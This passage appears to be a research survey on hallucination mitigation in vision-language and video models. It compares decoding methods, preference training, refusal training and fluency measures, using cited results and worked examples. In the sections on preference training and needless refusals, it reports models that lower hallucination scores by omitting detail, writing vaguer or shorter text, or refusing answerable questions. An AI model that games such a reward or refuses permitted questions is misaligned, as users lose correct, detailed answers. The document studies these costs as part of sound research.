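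Doubling the visual evidence may not be enough. If the conversation favours the false answer by 6 on the logarithmic scale and the picture counts against it by 2, the false answer leads by 4. Doubling the picture's contribution to 4 still leaves the false answer ahead by 2.

The cut-off may add to the problem. A correct reply has to reject the user's claim, perhaps starting with "there is no dog". If the model rates "there" less than a tenth as likely as the most likely first word, VCD can't start the answer that way.

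### Subtracting only where text and image conflict

A stronger subtraction would correct more of these errors, but it would also damage answers the model gets right from the text. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, measured this trade-off with pairs of pictures, such as a one-headed dog and a two-headed dog, that share the same question and answer options. When a model got the unusual picture wrong, it usually chose the answer it also preferred without the picture. That answer is typically correct for the ordinary picture, so subtracting it there can only do harm.

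Their method, Selective Prior Calibration (SPC), scores each answer option with and without the picture and subtracts a variable amount:

new score = score with the picture − λ × score without it

A small formula sets λ for each question from measures such as the confidence of the two sets of scores and whether they agree. Chen and colleagues fitted this formula on 70 pairs of pictures, so SPC needs some training data, although the vision-language model itself stays the same. SPC then changes the original answer only if the new one leads by a clear margin and the scores fit one of two predefined patterns.

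The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 230 other pairs.

| Model and question type | NoLan, unusual | NoLan, ordinary | SPC, unusual | SPC, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, multiple choice | +4.8 | −1.7 | +7.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, yes or no | +15.2 | −0.9 | +22.2 | −1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, multiple choice | +11.7 | −3.5 | +7.0 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, yes or no | +24.8 | −8.7 | +23.9 | −4.8 |

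Half of these pictures are unusual, which is far more than in most real use. If a share r is unusual, the overall change in accuracy is

r × change on unusual pictures + (1 − r) × change on ordinary pictures

For NoLan, this is positive in three of the four rows only if at least 23–26% of pictures are unusual, depending on the row. In the fourth, Qwen's yes-or-no questions, 6% is enough. SPC never needs more than 17%, and on Qwen's multiple-choice questions it helps at any share of unusual pictures. Some of these figures rest on very few answers, since a single picture accounts for 0.4 points.

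The evidence that λ should vary is less clear. With λ fixed at 0.8 and no check before changing an answer, Qwen gained 10.4 points on unusual multiple-choice pictures and lost 2.2 on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues choose settings using a score that adds the change on unusual pictures to half the change on ordinary ones. By that score, fixed subtraction beats the table's version of SPC in three of the four rows. SPC, however, does less damage when unusual pictures are rare.

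On 9,000 POPE questions, NoLan changed 572 of Qwen's greedy answers, correcting 299 and making 273 wrong. The net gain was 0.3 points, which fits the objection that NoLan's larger gains came from comparing it with sampled answers. SPC changed 17 answers and made 11 of them wrong, so it does little harm on ordinary object questions but doesn't reduce hallucination there either.

SPC also depends on the text-only run measuring the bias it is meant to subtract. On yes-or-no questions, the model may prefer "no" regardless of the question. With one rewording, SPC raised LLaVA's accuracy on unusual pictures by 82.2 points when the question mentioned the ordinary claim first, but lowered it by 43.0 points when the unusual claim came first.

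A more basic obstacle is that SPC needs a fixed list of possible answers, which free-form video dialogue doesn't have. In the answer "she pours it into the sink", for example, only the last word may conflict with what the text suggests.

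## What the penalties cost in fluency and detail

A user can switch off contrastive decoding if it spoils an answer, but a training loss changes the model itself, so it also affects answers that were already good. Suppose someone asks what the woman in the bedroom does with the box. A good answer is that she puts it on the bed, opens it and pulls out clothing. A model trained to avoid hallucination might garble the sentence, reply that it can't tell, or write only "she moves it", which is true but leaves out most of what happens. It might also answer this question well but have become worse at something unrelated, such as counting. Researchers measure these four problems in different ways.

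| Cost | Usual measures | What the measures can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical or unnatural text | Human ratings, perplexity | Perplexity can be low for repetitive text |
| Lost detail | Coverage, answer length | A long answer can mention few things |
| Needless refusal | Share of answerable questions declined | Vague answers that avoid the question |
| Weaker general ability | Benchmarks of other skills | Damage to free-form answers, if the questions are multiple-choice |

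### An example with 12 objects

Suppose a video shows 12 objects. One answer names 10 objects, 8 of them correctly, and another names 4, all correctly. The error rate is the share of named objects that are not in the video, and coverage is the share of the 12 that the answer names.

| Measure | Ten named, eight right | Four named, all right | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 0% | Four |
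| At least one false object | Yes | No | Four |
| Coverage | 67% | 33% | Ten |
| F1 (combines error rate and coverage) | 73% | 50% | Ten |
| Missed plus false objects, divided by 12 | 50% | 67% | Ten |

The more useful answer depends on how much harm a false object does. If each true object adds 1 point and each false one subtracts c points, the longer answer scores 8 − 2c and the shorter one scores 4, so the longer answer is better if c is below 2. A security guard who might stop someone over a red handbag would probably set c higher than a person looking for a clip to watch.

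The same scoring sets how sure a model should be before it mentions an object. If the object is there with probability p, mentioning it gains p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 2, the model should mention anything it is at least 67% sure of. A reward based only on the error rate sets no such threshold. The safest way to maximize it is to name only the object the model is surest of, or write something vague like "a person handles something".

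Longer answers tend to contain more errors. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that the still-image model InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. A model can therefore earn a reward for fewer hallucinations by writing shorter captions, without getting better at using the image.

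### Preference training and lost detail

The most direct test of this trade-off uses still images. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions of it that other researchers had trained with preference optimization. Each model described the same 500 photographs.

| Model | False object mentions | Coverage | F1 | Words | Kinds of object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
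| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 84 | 2.8 |

All four trained models mention fewer false objects than LLaVA but cover less of the picture, and none has a significantly higher F1. If each kind of object is counted once, LLaVA names about 2.4 true objects and 0.85 false ones per photograph, while RLAIF-V names about 2.0 true and 0.16 false. RLAIF-V loses one true object for about every two false ones it avoids. Under the scoring above, this is still an improvement if c is above roughly 0.5. For the other three models, the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.7.

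Lee then checked how much of the improvement LLaVA could match just by stopping earlier. At each word, a model also scores the option of ending the text, and Lee raised this score until LLaVA's coverage fell to that of each trained model. Stopping early reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's reduction in false mentions, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On another 500 photographs, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over LLaVA at equal coverage. On the AMBER benchmark, where RLAIF-V had lost little coverage, stopping early reproduced only 20% of its gain.

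The trained models cover less without stopping early, so answer length is a poor proxy for coverage. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than LLaVA but names a third fewer kinds of object. When Lee forced RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to keep writing, the models recovered only 2–9% of the lost coverage, because at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated something already named.

Restoring the lost detail also brings back false objects. LLaVA's own descriptions contain about half of the objects the three models miss, so Lee added the ones LLaVA was most confident about. On new photographs, this brought coverage to within a point of LLaVA's, but more than half of the added objects weren't in the picture. CHAIR-DPO's share of false objects rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, close to LLaVA's 26.9%. Some of the lost coverage probably came from guesses that happened to be right.

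Methods that change only the decoding often lose detail too. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on three still-image models in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* On LLaVA-NeXT, methods that produced fewer descriptions with a false object also tended to have lower coverage (correlation 0.73), although this is based on only a handful of methods. Two of the six, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination while preserving coverage.

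### Captions that improve on both counts

Training on video captions can also reduce omissions and false statements together. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, video-SALMONN 2, on preference pairs. A language model split each video's reference caption into events, then counted the events that a generated caption missed or hallucinated. The preferred caption generally had the lower total, so a caption couldn't be preferred just for leaving things out.

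| Model | Events missed | Events hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 65.3% | 5.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o, without sound | 16.6% | 17.2% | 33.8% |
| Tang and colleagues' model, supervised training only | 26.7% | 26.9% | 53.6% |
| Final video-SALMONN 2 | 6.9% | 6.8% | 13.7% |

Video-LLaVA has the lowest hallucination rate only because its captions mention so little. According to *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a later paper on the model, both rates divide by the number of events in the reference caption. Of the events each model mentions, about one in seven is hallucinated for Video-LLaVA, compared with one in fifteen for the final video-SALMONN 2. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Tang and colleagues tested the model with the same kind of score they had used to choose its training pairs.

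Whether hallucinations are counted per token or per caption also matters in *EVA-Cap* (2026), which describes a reward for covering more of a video's events. The average caption grew from 633 to 748 tokens, while hallucinations per 1,000 tokens stayed about the same (8.2 before and 8.1 after). Multiplying the two gives about 5.2 hallucinations per caption before and 6.1 after, an increase of about 17%, even though the added text was no less reliable than the rest.

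Human corrections can show what kind of fault a caption has. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), annotators corrected captions that six current models wrote for 196 short clips. They changed more of Qwen3.8-27B's summaries than Gemini 3.1 Pro's (47.4% compared with 41.5%), but changed at least 16 words in fewer of them (12.0% compared with 16.0%). Length was again a poor indicator of quality, since the median was 85 words for accepted summaries and 86 for rejected ones.

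### Needless refusals

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three video models to decline unanswerable questions, such as what breed a cat is when there is no cat in the clip. They measured excessive refusal as the share of previously correct answers that the trained model replaces with a refusal.

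| Model and training | Correct answers lost to refusal | Unanswerable questions newly declined | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, supervised | 50% | 66% | 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 14% | 59% | 49% |
| VideoChat2, supervised | 25% | 85% | 51% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 9% | 71% | 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, supervised | 10% | 67% | 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 8% | 64% | 53% |

Overall accuracy hides the difference. The two versions of Video-LLaVA are two points apart, yet one refuses half of the questions the original model got right and the other refuses a seventh. The test makes this look less serious than it is, because half of its questions are unanswerable. Before training, Video-LLaVA answered about 48% of the answerable questions correctly. Supervised training therefore costs about 24 correct answers per 100 answerable questions, and DPO about 7. If a correct refusal is worth as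 much as a correct answer, the supervised version comes out ahead only if at least 27% of questions are unanswerable. For DPO the figure is 10%. (This ignores changes to answers that were wrong before.)

A model can lose accuracy even if it rarely refuses to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that a still-image model declined 0.1% of questions with a valid image before training and 4.0% afterwards. A version with a separate gate for rejecting answers declined 8.2%. Wrong answers, rather than refusals, accounted for most of the accuracy these versions lost on ordinary image questions.

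### Tests of general ability

A model's score on a benchmark of other skills can stay the same while its answers lose detail. Lee found no significant change in the scores of the four preference-trained models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, even though the descriptions from all four covered less.

Averages can also hide changes in individual skills. In Fazli and colleagues' study, a decoding method called AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 6.4 points on MMStar's mathematics questions and lowered it by 10.4 points on science and technology. If the benchmark's six categories are equal in size, these changes are 16 and 26 questions out of 250, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

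### Measuring fluency

Perplexity is the most common automatic measure of fluency. A separate language model reads the answer and gives each word a probability:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the words)

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports a perplexity of 10.23 for a decoding method that suppresses hallucinations, compared with 11.75 for ordinary sampling and 10.50 for beam search. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. The paper describes perplexity as a rough proxy and calls for human evaluation before any stronger claim.

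Low perplexity can also be a sign of bad writing. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives an example from text-only models in which the two continuations with the lowest perplexity were one full of repetitions and one with very simple wording.

Perplexity is also a flawed measure of fluency for vision-language models, because the separate language model that computes it usually isn't given the picture. If that model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 after "the banana is" and "green" 0.1, then "the banana is green" has 1.7 times the perplexity of "the banana is yellow", even when the picture shows a green banana. A penalty that corrects errors like calling a green banana yellow could therefore make a model look less fluent.

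*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) includes a test that scores grammar, fluency, detail and word choice, each from 0 to 10. Tang and colleagues instead measured the share of captions with specific unnatural patterns after each round of preference training. The share was zero in the first two rounds, between 0.9% and 2.9% in rounds three to six, and 12.0% in round seven. They note that benchmark scores sometimes stayed high even when such patterns appeared, so a score for missed and hallucinated events would not have revealed them.

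Preference training doesn't always make text less fluent, though. The repetition rate of Tang and colleagues' model fell from 36.0% after supervised training to 1.4% after all the later stages.

### Penalizing grammar along with the shortcut

Penalizing every word that is predictable from text discourages grammatical writing as well as guessing. Yoon and colleagues therefore subtract answer-only features in Text Hallucination Regularization.

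*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* found that only 5.4% of the tokens in a model's answers on HallusionBench were visually associated, and 1.1% on MMHal-Bench. The exact shares depend on the paper's definition of such tokens, but a penalty applied equally to all tokens would mostly act on ones that don't need the image.

### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can also damage good answers by making them less probable. DPO's loss falls whenever the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers grows, even if both become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers ends up lower than before training. The lost probability goes to other answers. This is harmless if they mean the same thing as the preferred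 ones, but in some cases they mean the opposite.

Razin and colleagues trained the text-only model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, using a different prompt in each of ten runs. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more probable.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a word's score is a constant plus h times its position on a scale from no to yes, where h is the model's internal state. "Never" is at −2, "no" at −1 and "yes" at +1. Raising h by 2 lowers the score of "never" by 4 and that of "no" by 2, which widens the gap between them as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "yes" by 2.

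| Word | Before training | After raising h by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "no" (preferred) | 85% | 13.5% |
| "never" (rejected) | 5% | 0.1% |
| "yes" | 10% | 86.4% |

With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, although the model now gives the opposite answer.

The effect also occurs with full sentences. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using preference pairs in which both answers were often refusals, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have similar internal vectors. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. Preference pairs for hallucination often differ in a single phrase, but this alone doesn't show that they are risky.

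The evidence for vision-language models is weaker. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, trained the still-image model InternVL3-14B with DPO and found that its POPE score fell from 88.48 to 86.89. They attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, because the reward of the preferred answers rose during training and then declined to about +2. The reward is β (here 0.1) times the change in log-probability since the start of training, so a positive reward means the preferred answers were still more probable than before training. This doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement. The same training raised the model's score for following instructions from 0.480 to 0.500, so the damage wasn't general.

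ACPO, their alternative, reduces the push against the rejected answer once the gap is large enough:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − α × r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the two answers, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The target gap is 0.1 per token. If the two answers total 200 tokens and have rewards of +10 and −20, the target gap is 20, the actual gap is 30, and α falls to 0.5. ACPO raised the POPE score to 89.22. Fixing α at 1 returned it to 86.89, so the weight seems to matter, whether or not displacement is the reason.

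### Safeguards and their limits

Some losses, such as DreamRealm's, include a supervised term that trains the model on good answers. This works against likelihood displacement by making those answers more probable. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding a supervised term kept refusals from falling, although training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers raised refusals further.

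The source of the supervised text also matters. Tang and colleagues first added supervised training on the preferred captions, which the model had written itself. The model still produced unnatural text, as it did with plain DPO, and the captions improved less. When they used the reference captions instead, they could train for more rounds before unnatural text became common.

A second safeguard limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, training with such a limit gives each answer

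final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Two answers with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, so a garbled sentence stays as rare relative to an equally rewarded fluent one. This protection weakens if the reward slightly favours odd text. For example, if an odd caption starts out one ten-thousandth as probable as a natural one, its reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, one round of training multiplies that ratio by 2.7, to 0.00027, which is still negligible.

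However, Tang and colleagues replaced the frozen starting model after every round, so in their method these factors would multiply. In this example, the odd caption would be 4% as probable as the natural one after six rounds and 11% after seven. This compounding could explain why unnatural captions became common so suddenly. To fix this, they filtered out the unnatural captions and trained an earlier version of the model on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy, which brought the rate of unnatural captions back to zero.

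A tight limit on drift also makes it harder to correct a false answer that the starting model's language prior strongly favours.

A third safeguard is to penalize only selected words. HALVA compares only the phrases that differ between a true and a false description, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage rose slightly after this training. Selecting words this way puts less direct pressure on grammar, but the training can still harm grammar because all words share the same network.

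### How often researchers measure fluency

Fazli and colleagues write that most studies of hallucination mitigation mainly report hallucination rates and do little to test detail or general ability. No one seems to have published a count of how many papers on hallucination losses measure fluency directly. Tang and colleagues' count of unnatural captions is one of the few direct measurements of fluency for a video model, and it covers only patterns they had chosen in advance.

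The evidence is especially thin for video-grounded dialogue. The fluency ratings for Text Hallucination Regularization cover only questions about sound and don't include the same model without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on fluency is unknown. The published results also don't include coverage or needless refusals. Studies of captions can't substitute for these measurements, because a dialogue answer is often a single sentence, and "yes, he does" may be all the detail a question needs. Questions such as "what happens after she opens the box?" would be a better test of coverage, because a model can answer them truthfully and still leave out most of what happened.
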